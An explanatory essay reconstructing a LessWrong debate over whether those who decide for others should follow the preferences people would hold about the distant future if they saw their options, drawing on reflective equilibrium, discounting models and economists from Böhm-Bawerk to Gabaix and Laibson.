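# Acting on the preferences people would have about the distant future if they saw their options

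## The argument, its premises and where it comes from

An idealised preference is one that a person would have under specified better conditions, such as more information or more reflection. Economists and moral philosophers use the notion to respect what people want without deferring to their mistakes. It matters most where one party decides for another, as a guardian does for a patient or a government for its citizens. The decider can follow what the other person wants now or what that person would want after examining the matter more closely, and these can differ widely when the consequences are decades away. Many people give little weight to what may happen in twenty years. According to one argument, this is mostly because they do not see how their choices today limit what can happen then, and anyone who decides for them should follow the preferences they would have if they did.

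The argument comes from an August 2024 comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. Seth Herd (2024), in *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, was responding to *On the value of advancing progress*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) argued that the value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. Herd liked the essay but doubted that such reasoning would move many people, because they "usually barely care about possibilities even twenty years out". Herd mentioned decision-making studies, which find that people discount the future steeply, but relied mainly on talking to people and watching how politics and business work. Longtermism is the view that people now should do much more to protect the interests of future generations. Herd concluded that most people do not hold this view, so warnings about artificial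 general intelligence (AGI) should concern the near term.

Herd acknowledged that Scott Alexander had made the same case two years earlier in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). Alexander thought it more effective to tell listeners under fifty that AI might kill them and everyone they know than to ask them to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. In reply, the philosopher Will MacAskill was not sure that the near-term message works better. He cited tests by the research group Rethink Priorities in which the educated public reacted about equally well to both framings, and one of the best-liked messages was about a good future for one's great-grandchildren. That is some evidence against Herd's bleak starting point, though people can approve of a message without being willing to give up anything for the future. MacAskill also worried about support based only on near-term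 fear, because people who come to think the danger is small compared with the benefits to themselves may want AI to develop faster.

### Five premises

Herd had asked which arguments would persuade people as they are. Seed, a commenter under Herd's post, thought it better to ask what people would do if they had "more tangible options" and could settle on trade-offs that they explicitly endorsed. Seed's reply can be set out in the following steps.

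1. People give little weight to what may happen twenty years from now.
2. They do so mostly because they do not see how their present options constrain what can happen then.
3. If they saw those options, they would reach a reflective equilibrium (a state in which their particular judgments and general principles fit together and they endorse the result) that gives such outcomes more weight.
4. Preferences that do not follow from such an equilibrium are not the ones to treat as central.
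5. Whoever acts for a person who cannot get there should follow what that person's preferences would point to.

If all five hold, a person who decides for others should give outcomes twenty years off more weight than those others now give them.

Premises 1 to 3 are psychological. The first is a description, that people neglect distant outcomes. The second is a causal claim, that they do so because they don't see their options. The third is a prediction about what they would settle on if they saw them, which Seed hedges with "plausibly". Premises 4 and 5 are ethical, so no experiment could show that unreflective preferences deserve less authority, or that a trustee ought to follow the preferences a beneficiary would have reached.

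The ethical premises can hold even if the prediction fails. Suppose that people who understood their options perfectly still cared as little about the 2040s as they did before. A representative who accepted premises 4 and 5 would still have to follow their idealised preferences, but those would match what people already want, so the representative would have no justification for giving later years extra weight. The prediction can also be right when the ethical premises are wrong. An official might have no right to build an expensive flood barrier against the present votes of a coastal town's citizens, even if they would want it once they understood what would happen without it.

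The causal claim is less important than its place in the argument suggests. Seed needs it as a reason to believe the prediction, but it gives only partial support. Someone who stopped thinking about the 2040s because nothing seemed to affect that decade may keep the habit after learning otherwise. A closer look may also show that a particular option constrains very little. The prediction could also be true even if the causal claim is false, because a person who neglects later years out of impatience might decide not to act on it after seeing what they would lose.

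Twenty years is a short time by longtermist standards. A forty-year-old who ignores the next twenty years ignores, among other things, their own life at sixty. So over that period, Seed's argument does not depend on the claim that future generations count as much as people alive today, and someone who rejects longtermism could accept all five premises.

### Surface preferences and idealised ones

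In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a preference is a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". Not caring about the 2040s therefore becomes a preference only when the person ranks two specific things, such as £100 today above £1,000 in twenty years.

A surface preference is one that a person states or acts on now, with the information and attention they happen to have. The phrase is Seed's, but the contrast with idealised preferences is much older than the thread. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi separated a person's actual preferences, which appear in choices and statements, from their informed preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Medication A is the best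 treatment, but Ron believes that B is and asks for it. His actual preference is therefore for B, while his informed preference is for A. Harsanyi adds that nobody can observe an informed preference directly, since it is a theoretical construct about what someone would want under conditions that don't exist.

Ron's case is easy because Ron's goal, to recover, never changes. Ron is just wrong about the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example: a person prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe that fluoride prevents cavities, and may drop the preference if they stop believing this. Followers of David Hume hold that criticism of preferences can expose a false belief about means or an inconsistency, but cannot show that a basic preference, one that depends on no other, is wrong.

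Premise 3 can therefore be read in two ways. On the modest reading, people already care about how things will be in twenty years, and seeing their options would show them that they can affect it. On the ambitious reading, seeing their options would make them care more about those years for their own sake. Seed's wording mostly supports the modest reading, since "the preferences they already had" would lead people to a longer view. This reading is compatible with Hume's position. The ambitious reading needs an explanation of why information would change a basic preference.

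People may also lack definite preferences about the distant future. Seed remarks that people who have to imagine "a big empty future full of vague possibility" will naturally be ambivalent, and ambivalence can mean that they have no ranking of the options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a gap may have exactly one resolution, which more knowledge or reflection would uncover, or it may have several possible resolutions or none. If there are several, a representative under premise 5 has no single set of preferences to follow.

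Definitions also differ on how much better the conditions must be. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom the encyclopedia quotes, asks for thorough deliberation with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Seed asks at one point for knowledge of "all their available options" and a few lines later only for "more of the context". The second standard is much easier to meet, because a conscientious guardian often has more of the context than the patient, whereas no human being knows all the available options.

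Seed uses "principal", a term from law and economics, for the person or group on whose behalf someone else decides. Seed does not say who the decider is. The duty in premise 5 applies only if the decider knows that the principal cannot get the opportunity to reach an equilibrium. If the principal can get it, the natural course is to supply the information and let the principal choose. The duty to decide by idealised preferences covers the remaining cases, and how many there are depends on how hard it is to show people their options.

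### What twenty years does to the weight of an outcome

"Little weight" can be defined more precisely. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use "time discounting" for caring less about a future consequence for any reason, including uncertainty and changing tastes, and "time preference" more narrowly for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. Similarly, pure time preference means caring less about an outcome only because it comes later. Another commenter in the thread, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, made much the same distinction between caring less about the future and doubting that it will arrive.

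The standard model, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, puts all the reasons into a single annual rate *r*. An outcome *t* years away then keeps the fraction

D = 1 / (1 + r)^t

of its present weight. This fraction is the discount factor. At 2% a year, 1.02 multiplied by itself twenty times is about 1.49, and 1 divided by 1.49 is 0.67, so the outcome keeps 67% of its weight. At 5% the divisor is about 2.65 and the outcome keeps 38%.

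| Annual rate | Weight left after 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 91% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 67% | 37% | 14% |
| 3.5% | 50% | 18% | 3% |
| 5% | 38% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 12% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.001% |

The range from 2% to 5% comes from the thread. Herd had written that utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, clearly implies longtermism. A commenter named Noosphere89 objected that this holds only if the discount rate is zero, close to zero or falling over time, and gave 2–5% as an example of a rate at which it doesn't. Herd answered that a person who applies such a discount does not count everyone equally, and so is not a utilitarian in the usual sense. Noosphere89's point is plainly right over a century. Over twenty years, however, the same rates leave an outcome with between a third and two thirds of its weight,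 which is a good deal more than "barely" caring. Cutting its weight to a tenth over that period would take a rate of about 12% a year. If Herd's description of people is accurate, something stronger than ordinary discounting is affecting how much they care about the future.

Governments also discount the future, but pure time preference can be a small part of the rate they use. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which guides British officials in appraising public projects, sets a standard rate of 3.5% for the first thirty years. Of this, 2 percentage points reflect the expectation that people will be richer and so gain less from an extra pound, and 1 point allows for catastrophic risk. The remaining half a point is pure time preference, which on its own would give an outcome twenty years away 91% of the weight of one today. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent review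 for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom recommended lowering the standard rate to 3% and leaving pure time preference at 0.5%. They note that pure time preference is zero on some views of welfare, and that there are few good empirical estimates of what society prefers.

Premise 2 would work as follows. Suppose a person discounts future well-being at 2% a year and is considering a precaution that lowers their well-being by 10 units now and may secure a benefit of 100 units in twenty years. That benefit counts for 67 units today. If the person believes that the precaution raises the chance of the benefit by 5 percentage points, it is worth about 3 units and they refuse. If they learn that it raises the chance by 30 points, it is worth about 20 units and they accept, though their discount rate has not changed. An observer who knew the true figure was 30 points, and assumed that the person knew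 it too, would have taken the earlier refusal as a sign of a discount rate above 5.6%. Neglect that comes from a poor view of one's options can therefore look like impatience, and Seed claims that most neglect is of this kind.

### Herd's reply

Herd conceded a good part of this, agreeing that people will care more if their decisions clearly matter to the outcome, or if they are helped to imagine a very good or very bad future. Herd thought that research on decision-making had established the effect of imagination "pretty thoroughly", but named no studies.

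Herd objected that with AI, it is "quite unclear and vigorously argued" which actions help which outcomes. Some serious people want to slow development down, as the campaign group PauseAI does, and others want to speed up the defensive uses of the technology. Seed had acknowledged that the hard part is showing that good outcomes depend on what people do now. Herd argued that experts who have studied the options for years still disagree about their effects.

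This damages the argument if seeing one's options means knowing what each will bring about, because then nobody can reach the equilibrium or say what it would contain. Harsanyi's definition of a well-informed person avoids this problem. Since no one can predict the future, the definition requires only a list of likely scenarios, with probabilities that reflect the best information available. Idealised preferences of this sort can exist even when experts disagree. But they may be of limited use to a representative, who could be confident that the principal would care more about the 2040s and still not know whether to press for slower or faster development. Seed's answer was to do some of each, by slowing the building of AI agents as far as possible and using AI that does not act as an agent to help monitor computing power around the world.

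Herd had also questioned, in a footnote to the original post, whether people need to make their values more consistent. Herd suggested that people may be better off following the preferences they happen to have, while avoiding drastic inconsistency, than adopting a more consistent set of values that clashes with what they feel. This bears on premise 4 because a reflective equilibrium is more coherent than most people's actual values, and Herd denied that coherence alone gives values authority. Seed replied that people would care more about consistency "if they knew more about its implications". As a defence of premise 4, this reply is circular, because it uses a prediction about what informed people would want to show that informed preferences should count.

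Herd's last complication was that an option may be good for the near future and bad for the distant future. Herd and many others in the debate think that faster development would probably make the world better for a few years and then leave humanity dead or obsolete. The choice then depends on how much weight a person gives to later years. Suppose, with invented figures, that going faster brings a gain of 50 soon and a loss of 100 in twenty years. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the loss counts for 67 and a person should refuse. At 5% it counts for 38, and the same person, with the same beliefs about what each option leads to, should accept.

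## Reflective equilibrium applied to preferences

Seed wants representatives to follow the preferences that people would hold in reflective equilibrium. Philosophers devised that method for rules of logic and principles of justice, and preferences fit it less neatly. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he asked what justifies a rule of inference. He answered that people amend a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. For example, someone who assumes that whatever has happened every day so far will also happen tomorrow must conclude that they will never die, so they have to qualify the rule. A gambler who expects heads because the last five tosses were tails has to give up the inference. Goodman admitted that this looks circular but thought the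 circle was virtuous, because rules and inferences support each other by agreeing.

### Judgments, principles and background theories

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) applied the same mutual adjustment to justice and named the result reflective equilibrium. Rawls starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are in a position to judge well and want to get the answer right. He leaves out judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from one answer. He assumes his readers are sure that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, but much less sure how a society should distribute wealth. Good principles fit the firm convictions and give guidance where people are unsure. When a principle conflicts with a firm conviction, people may revise either, since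 even the firmest convictions are only "provisional fixed points".

A hospital manager, for example, might believe that it is fair to treat patients in order of arrival, but also judge that someone having a heart attack should go ahead of someone with a sprained ankle who came earlier. The manager is far surer of this judgment than of the principle, and so changes the principle so that the most urgent cases go first and order of arrival settles the rest. The manager then tries the new principle on other cases and finds that it forbids letting a generous donor jump the queue, which had seemed acceptable. This time the manager drops the judgment, recognizing that it was influenced by what the manager stood to gain from pleasing the donor. The adjustments end when the principle and the remaining judgments agree and the manager knows why they do.

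So far the manager has reached only a narrow reflective equilibrium, which matches principles to a person's initial judgments and changes those judgments only a little. The philosopher Norman Daniels, who did most to develop the method after Rawls, contrasted this with a wide equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a wide equilibrium also includes rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as those about psychology, economics or personal identity. One rival principle would have the hospital save as many years of life as possible, which often puts the young ahead of the old. If the manager finds the argument for it compelling, the old principle, the judgments and the background beliefs no longer fit together, and the manager has to adjust them again. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*,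 the person need not favour any one type of belief, and decides what to revise by what seems most likely to be true after thorough reflection.

To guard against circularity, Daniels added that a background theory should support a principle on grounds partly independent of the judgments the principle already fits. Otherwise the theory only restates those judgments.

Rawls doubted that anyone can reach the wide ideal, because nobody can examine every possible conception of justice and every relevant argument. In practice he compared his theory with a few leading rivals. He also thought the result "not necessarily stable", since a new case or argument may upset it. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a 2013 comment on LessWrong, the forum where Seed wrote, points out that philosophers usually use the term for a temporary fit among someone's judgments, while many on the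 forum use it for the final state that a person would reach after considering all possible moral arguments. Seed's version falls between the two, because it requires knowing all the options but does not mention all the arguments.

Rawls and Daniels also differ over what an equilibrium should show. In *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, John Mikhail argues that Rawls's account is partly psychological, whereas Daniels deliberately made his non-psychological. Seed needs both a psychological account, to support the prediction in premise 3, and a method that justifies its results, to support premise 4.

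### What changes when the inputs are preferences

Suppose Nora, who lives in a coastal town, can vote to spend the town's money either on rebuilding the high street or on a flood barrier at the same price. The barrier will make little difference for twenty years, after which higher seas will put the primary school at risk. Nora prefers the high street. She also holds that a child's safety should not depend on the child's date of birth. She sees no conflict between the two because she assumes the town can build the barrier in fifteen years. Then she learns that it can't, because the barrier has to stand on a strip of land that the owner is about to sell for housing.

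Nora's preference fitted her principle until she found out what her present choice would rule out. Seed thinks that most neglect of the future is like this. But her preference for the high street is not a considered judgment in Rawls's sense, because she stands to gain from a better high street. Rawls has good reason to filter out such judgments about justice, since self-interest distorts them. If Nora applied the same filter to her preferences, she would have to discard most of them, because people generally want things that benefit them. She would lose the preference for the high street and keep the principle about children, which would settle the choice in favour of the barrier before she had reflected at all. An equilibrium of preferences needs a milder filter, under which Nora must be calm, attentive and sure of what she wants, but may want it because it benefits her.

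People are also under less pressure to revise their preferences than their judgments. When two judgments contradict each other, at least one is mistaken. But Nora can believe that the town ought to build the barrier and still want the high street without contradicting herself. To reconcile the two, she has to rank the options all things considered and endorse the ranking. Seed seems to mean this in asking for an equilibrium that "explicitly endorses particular tradeoffs". Many preferences never face such a test, since someone who prefers tea to coffee needs no principle to justify the preference.

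Rawls says a desire can be criticised because it depends on a false belief, or because it comes from hasty generalisation, an accidental association in childhood, or an overreaction to a period of deprivation or anxiety. Someone who learns where a desire came from may find that it loses its appeal, or that it matters more to them than they had realised. Nora might discover that she wants the new high street mainly because her parents' shop failed on the old one. Rawls would not think she should drop the wish for that reason alone, since a desire with an unfortunate origin can still fit well into a person's life.

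### Two ways to settle Nora's conflict

Nora may change her preference. She asks whether she would give up the new high street to remove the same flood risk from the pupils now at the school, and is sure that she would. Under her principle, she then has no reason to treat the pupils of 2046 differently. Before settling on the barrier, she considers whether the principle would require the town to spend everything on safety. She does not think the town must do that even for today's children, because she is happy for it to keep a swimming pool open when it could pay for another ambulance. So she restates the principle more precisely, as the view that equal risks to children count equally, whenever the children are born. This fits her view of the pool and supports the barrier.

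Nora may instead change the principle. She notices that she formed it by thinking about cases such as a vaccination programme that leaves out one year's births, where a single authority is responsible for all the children. The adults of 2046 will decide whether to live in the town and where to put its school, so she concludes that they will be responsible for the children's safety. Her revised principle is that whoever is responsible for children must protect them equally, whatever their dates of birth. She then considers burying poisonous waste that will leak in twenty years. This seems plainly wrong to her, so she adds that nobody may create a danger for later children, even if other people will be responsible for protecting them. She thinks the sea creates the flood risk, not the town, so she can still vote for the high street.

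A neighbour could object that letting the strip go for housing takes away a protection that later adults could have built. That looks more like burying the waste than leaving a problem alone. Nora can answer that those adults will still be able to move the school to higher ground. Her belief that each generation must see to its own safety must also meet Daniels's requirement of independent support. If she holds it only because it saves her high street, it adds nothing to her original wish. If she already reasons this way about public debt and old bridges, it is a real part of her outlook. She could pass these checks on either route, and she would know the same facts about the barrier at the end of both.

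Philosophers usually describe the method without giving a rule for choosing between the two. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) noted that philosophers had widely discussed and invoked the method but had almost never tried to state it formally, and they proposed a formal model. Without such a rule, Nora has to rely on her own sense of what she can accept when deciding how much conviction to give up in one place for a better fit in another.

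### What Seed's phrase combines

Seed asks for an equilibrium "with knowledge about all their available options". This demands much more than consistency. Preferences are inconsistent if, for example, they run in a circle, so that Nora prefers the high street to the barrier, the barrier to a tax cut, and the tax cut to the high street. Her preferences could be consistent even if she had never thought about the children of 2046. To be in equilibrium, she must also have compared her preferences with her principles and endorsed the result. Herd doubted that people should adopt consistent values that clash with what they feel. This doubt is less of a problem for a wide equilibrium, because a person who feels strongly enough can keep the feeling and give up the principle.

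Being informed is also separate from being in equilibrium. Nora was in equilibrium with a false belief before she heard about the strip of land, and was out of equilibrium once she knew the truth. Full-information accounts, which identify what is good for a person with what they would want if fully and vividly informed, do not require her to have any general principles.

Rawls uses a different notion, deliberative rationality, to define a person's own good. He takes it from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who defined a person's future good as what they would now want if they accurately foresaw and adequately pictured the consequences of every course open to them. For Rawls, the best plan of life is the one a person would choose after such careful reflection, with no errors of reasoning and no misconceptions about what they really want. *Deliberative rationality* (2015), an entry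 in a reference work on Rawls, describes it as a capacity for choosing among the options that explicit principles of rational choice leave open. Deliberative rationality does not restrict what a person may want. Rawls imagines a talented mathematician whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepts that counting grass is this man's good if his nature allows him no other enjoyment.

Seed's phrase combines reflective equilibrium with Sidgwick's condition about foreseeing every course of conduct. Elsewhere in the thread, Seed asks for vividness, proposing to describe a utopia and the lives of the people in it so that listeners can see what depends on their cooperation. But Seed does not adopt all of Rawls's account of deliberative rationality, which rules out caring less about a part of one's life merely because it is further off. If Seed adopted that rule, premise 3 would be partly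 true by definition, because a person who discounted their own later years merely for being later would not count as having deliberated properly. Reflective equilibrium has no such rule, so it remains an open question whether people who reach it would give more weight to the 2040s.

Rawls also holds that a rational person deliberates only as long as the likely improvement is worth the effort. Even a person who dislikes deliberating is not irrational if they accept the consequences. The dislike becomes irrational when it leads to misadventures that the person would later admit they should have thought about. Many people who ignore the next twenty years may therefore be choosing sensibly given what they know, following what Rawls calls a subjectively rational plan. The objectively rational plan is the one they would choose with full information, and a representative under premise 5 has to look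 for something like it.

No one knows all their options, so a representative has to compare the leading candidates, as Rawls did with theories of justice. This works only if the list of candidates is good. Suppose the town could buy the strip of land for a twentieth of the price of the barrier and decide later whether to build. Nora could then have most of her high street and keep the option of a barrier, and she might endorse this under either version of her principle. If her adviser left the purchase off the list, she would revise a preference or a principle to resolve a conflict she could have avoided.

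### Dependence on the starting point and on bad inputs

Rawls conceded that people's initial judgments and the course of their reflection may affect the conclusions they reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and framing of cases affected even professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Nora might choose the barrier if she first pictured the flooded school, and the high street if she first thought about who will be responsible in 2046. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI adviser that could reveal such effects. It simulates copies of a person's younger self to show what the person would have valued had they read the same philosophers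 in a different order.

Defenders reply that a wide equilibrium includes psychology among its background theories, so people can learn about order effects and correct for them. The reply is partly right. If Nora learns that she favours whichever consideration she heard first, she can go through the considerations again in reverse order. If she reaches the same answer, she has better reason to trust it. If she reaches a different one, she knows that her conclusion depended partly on the order, but not which order to prefer.

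The philosopher Richard Brandt raised the more basic objection that people's confidence in their initial judgments is no evidence that those judgments are credible, so making them coherent may produce only a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath give the example of someone who is confident, after calm thought, that morality requires killing at random. Wide equilibrium partly answers this objection, since a person who has faced rival theories and arguments will usually have a more credible view than one who has not. A few people will still keep their terrible convictions. T. M. Scanlon answers that one can accept that a person followed the method conscientiously and still deny that their conclusions are justified.

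Scanlon's answer protects the method but creates a problem for premise 5. Suppose Nora wants no barrier because most of the children near the school belong to a minority she despises, and she still feels this way in equilibrium. A representative who must follow her idealised preferences would have to leave the school exposed. The objection matters much less for preferences that concern only the person who has them. A guardian can arrange the grass-counter's life around counting grass without believing grass-counting is worthwhile. But when an idealised preference puts other people at risk, the representative needs an independent limit on what they may do for a principal, and the method does not supply one.

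### Acting for someone with more than one equilibrium

Nora's case has at least two stable outcomes, and critics of the method think such cases are common. One person's judgments may fit together in several ways, or may drift from one equilibrium to another over the years even when the facts stay the same. The 2013 comment on LessWrong suggests that philosophers have no grounds for assuming a person has a final equilibrium at all, since someone who keeps reviewing the arguments might never stop changing their mind.

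Scanlon advises two people who disagree to go back to where their reasoning divided and ask whether either step was a mistake. The same advice suits one person with two possible conclusions. If neither step was a mistake, Scanlon is content to say that both views are equally justified. A philosopher can reasonably stop there, but an official acting for Nora has to choose between building the barrier and letting the land go.

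If the official cannot show Nora both routes and let her choose, the official should start with what her equilibria have in common. In both, Nora accepts that someone must protect the children of 2046, and in both she may want the town to buy the strip of land, so the official has good authority to buy it. The same approach can work for a whole town. In his later work, Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and moral outlooks support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. One resident might want to keep the strip out of religious duty, another for the sake of grandchildren, and a third to protect the value of their house.

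If buying the land is impossible, the official has to choose between the equilibria. The official could pick the one that requires the fewest changes to what Nora now thinks, since it is most recognisably hers, but this favours her surface preferences and moves back towards narrow equilibrium. The official could instead pick the one she would be more likely to reach, but which one that is may depend on the circumstances. If her answer depends on which argument she hears first, an official who imagines the conversation also chooses the order, and can get whichever result they wanted from the start.

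Premise 4 helps the official less than it first seems to. Under it, surface preferences lack central authority insofar as they do not follow from a reflective equilibrium. Nora's preference for the high street follows from one of her equilibria, so the premise gives no reason to set it aside, and her actual vote could reasonably break the tie. The only equilibria that count are those Nora could reach from her own judgments, with background beliefs that she holds on other grounds. This restriction answers the objection that almost any preference would pass because one can invent coherent principles to fit nearly anything. Many surface preferences would fail the test, including any that rest on the false belief that the town can always build the barrier later.

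Premise 3 therefore has to be stronger than Seed's wording suggests. A representative can justify overruling people's current preferences only if those people would care more about the 2040s in every, or nearly every, equilibrium they might reasonably reach, not just in one.

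## Reasons people give distant outcomes little weight

Whether people would care more about the 2040s after reflection depends partly on why they care so little now. According to Seed, they care little because they do not see how their options limit what can happen. But a resident of Nora's coastal town could ignore the floods of 2046 for several other reasons and still vote the same way.

In the thread under Herd's post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguished two of these reasons, "intrinsic preference discounting" and "uncertain-value discounting". Only the first involves caring less about later dates. The second reflects the chance that a benefit will never arrive, for example because a supernova destroys everyone first. Hatfield-Dodds thought that economists often mistake people's doubt that a benefit will arrive for impatience. A representative has to distinguish the two. If someone overestimates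 the danger of supernovas, a representative who knows the true risk can use that instead. But caring less about later dates may not involve a mistake, though philosophers disagree about whether such a preference is rational.

Many residents who ignore the floods will have no settled view about whether the floods will come, and they may not be impatient either. Economists had described other reasons people give distant outcomes little weight more than a century before the thread.

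### Older explanations

The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1889), gave several reasons why people value present goods above future ones. One is that many people expect to be better off later. A peasant who has lost a harvest, or a young doctor with no money, needs a shilling now more than he will need one in ten years. A clerk of fifty who earns £100 a year may expect perhaps £30 a year at sixty, but he still has no reason to prefer a future shilling to a present one, because he can save the present one until he needs it.

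This reasoning suits money better than safety, because the town can't save this year's dry classrooms for the pupils of 2046. The expectation that people will be richer is also a reason to discount future goods, rather than future well-being. Broome, in *Discounting the Future* (1994), observes that economists typically count future goods for less than present ones when they assess public plans, as the Treasury does in allowing for rising incomes. But a child who drowns loses as much in a rich town as in a poor one. Robinson, in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* (1990), points out that later generations will inherit more capital and technical knowledge, but also depleted resources and toxic waste. The strip of land will have houses on it by 2046, so residents can't assume that the town will then be able to afford any protection it needs.

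Böhm-Bawerk gave three further reasons, which apply even to people who don't expect to become richer. People form an incomplete picture of their future needs, because their imagination is too weak or they won't make the effort, so they overlook some of those needs when they choose. They also knowingly give in to temptation, like a man who spends his whole salary on payday. And they may die before the benefit arrives. He was sure this risk would not make a healthy middle-aged man value £100 due next year any less, but he thought it did lower the value of payments due in twenty years or more. He still considered it much less important than the other two reasons, partly because people care about their heirs.

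He was not certain that weakness of will is a separate cause. The man who spends his salary may know in a general way that he will regret it, but not vividly enough to stop him. If so, a more vivid view of the consequences would help him as much as it helps someone who never thought ahead. If not, he will go on spending despite the information that Seed proposes to give people, because he already has it.

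The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou thought people give distant outcomes little weight mainly because they misperceive them. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he wrote that people's "telescopic faculty is defective", so that they see future pleasures on a smaller scale. He thought he could prove this because past pleasures seem to shrink in the same way, once one allows for the tendency to forget unpleasant events. This supports his view but doesn't prove it, since someone who perceived past and future accurately might show the same pattern if they cared more about whatever is close to the present in either direction. Pigou also applied his explanation to pleasures of a given size that are certain to occur, which leave little to misperceive. In those cases, misperception is hard to distinguish from pure time preference.

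Pigou treated weak concern for other people as a further cause. The proceeds of a long investment often go to someone else, who may be a close relative or a person the investor "scarcely cares" about. The longer the investment lasts, the more likely it is that the investor's children and friends will have died too. Financial markets can reduce this problem. Someone who puts £100 into a fifty-year project that earns 5% a year may be able to sell the claim for £105 after one year, and the buyer can do the same, so nobody has to wait fifty years. Pigou noted that this does not help a landowner who plants a forest. It would also be little help to someone funding a flood barrier, except to the extent that the barrier raises house prices.

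People may also give distant outcomes little weight because they believe their choice makes no difference, a cause Herd touched on in replying to Seed. A resident can picture the floods clearly and dread them, but still ignore them when voting because one vote in ten thousand will decide nothing. That belief is usually true for a single voter but false for the council, so a council that copies the resident's indifference is relying on a judgment about the resident's own lack of power. Seed's conclusion is easiest to defend in this case, because the resident does not have to start caring about anything new.

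| Why a resident ignores the floods of 2046 | What a clear view of the options would do |
|---|---|
| They care less about anything that comes later (pure time preference) | Nothing by itself |
| They doubt that the floods will come | Raise or lower their estimate of the risk |
| They expect the town to be richer and better able to cope | Show which losses money can repair |
| They have only a vague picture of what a flood would do (poor foresight) | Bring the perceived harm closer to the true harm |
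| They believe that their choice makes no difference | Correct the belief if it is false, confirm it if it is true |
| They care little about the people who will live there | Nothing by itself |

Seed's explanation covers the fourth and fifth rows, and perhaps part of the second and third.

### A patient person with a poor view

In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) examine how poor foresight would affect a person who has no pure time preference. They compare this person to a driver who sees what looks like a small pothole in the distance and realizes that it is large only when it is too late to avoid it. The driver's mistake does not imply indifference to future impacts.

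In their model, an event *t* years away has a true value *u*, which the person cannot observe. The person can imagine the event, and this produces a signal

s = u + ε

where ε is a random error that averages zero. The person also has a prior, which is a belief about what events of this kind are usually worth. It takes the form of a bell curve with mean μ and variance *w*. If the error is also bell-shaped, with variance *v*, the best estimate is an average of the signal and the prior mean, in which each counts in proportion to its precision (1 divided by its variance). The signal's share is

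D = (1/v) / (1/v + 1/w) = 1 / (1 + v/w)

and the estimate is μ + D(s − μ). Since the errors average zero, a large number of people imagining the same event would, on average, perceive its value as

μ + D(u − μ).

Distant events are harder to imagine, so *v* rises with *t*. Gabaix and Laibson pay most attention to the case in which it rises in a straight line. If each year adds the same amount to *v*, and α stands for that amount divided by *w*, then v/w equals αt and

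D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt).

When the prior mean is zero, the perceived value is D(t) times *u*, so D(t) acts as an ordinary discount factor. Gabaix and Laibson imagine a "confused social scientist" who fits a standard model to such people's choices. The scientist would recover D(t) exactly and report it as a time preference, although none of these people has one. They call this as-if discounting, behaviour that looks like pure time preference but comes from seeing the future unclearly.

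In their main example, α is 0.1 a year and μ is 1, so the person expects events of this kind to be mildly good. For an event twenty years away, αt is 2 and D is 1/3. A benefit with a true value of 3 then looks like 1 + (1/3)(3 − 1), or 1.67. A harm with a true value of −1 looks like 1 + (1/3)(−1 − 1), or +0.33.

| Years away | D | A true value of 3 looks like | A true value of 0.5 looks like | A true value of −1 looks like |
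|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.83 | +0.33 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 0.92 | +0.67 |

Ordinary discounting could not produce the last column, because a discount factor shrinks a harm towards zero but never turns it into a benefit. Someone who cared less about 2046 would still pay a little to prevent the harm, whereas the person in the model would pay a little to bring it about. The column for 0.5 is a problem for Seed because it shows a small benefit that looks better the further away it is, and anyone who saw that benefit clearly would give it less weight. Gabaix and Laibson expect the prior mean to be close to zero in many cases, since good and bad events are both common, in which case distant benefits and harms both look smaller than they are.

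In a second version of the model, the event consists of *N* parts and the person thinks of only *n* of them, so D equals n/N. A flood at the school might involve a dozen things that matter to a resident, from injured pupils to a year of lessons in a church hall. If the resident thinks of four of them, she responds to a third of the true harm. Gabaix and Laibson suppose that each part takes more effort to picture the further off it is, so a sensible person pictures fewer parts of distant events. They show that under some assumptions the person also spends less total effort on distant events than on near ones. This version is closest to Seed's claim, since an option that a person never thinks of is a missing part. People may neglect the 2040s without being impatient or careless, as Rawls's account of deliberation also allows.

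### What a representative may correct

Gabaix and Laibson deny that as-if discounting has "normative import". It would disappear if people were fully informed, so it is no evidence of how much they care about later years. A council that gave the 2040s little weight out of respect for residents' choices would be deferring to choices that reflect how poorly residents can foresee the floods. Where neglect has this cause, the model supports Seed's view that surface preferences should not be central.

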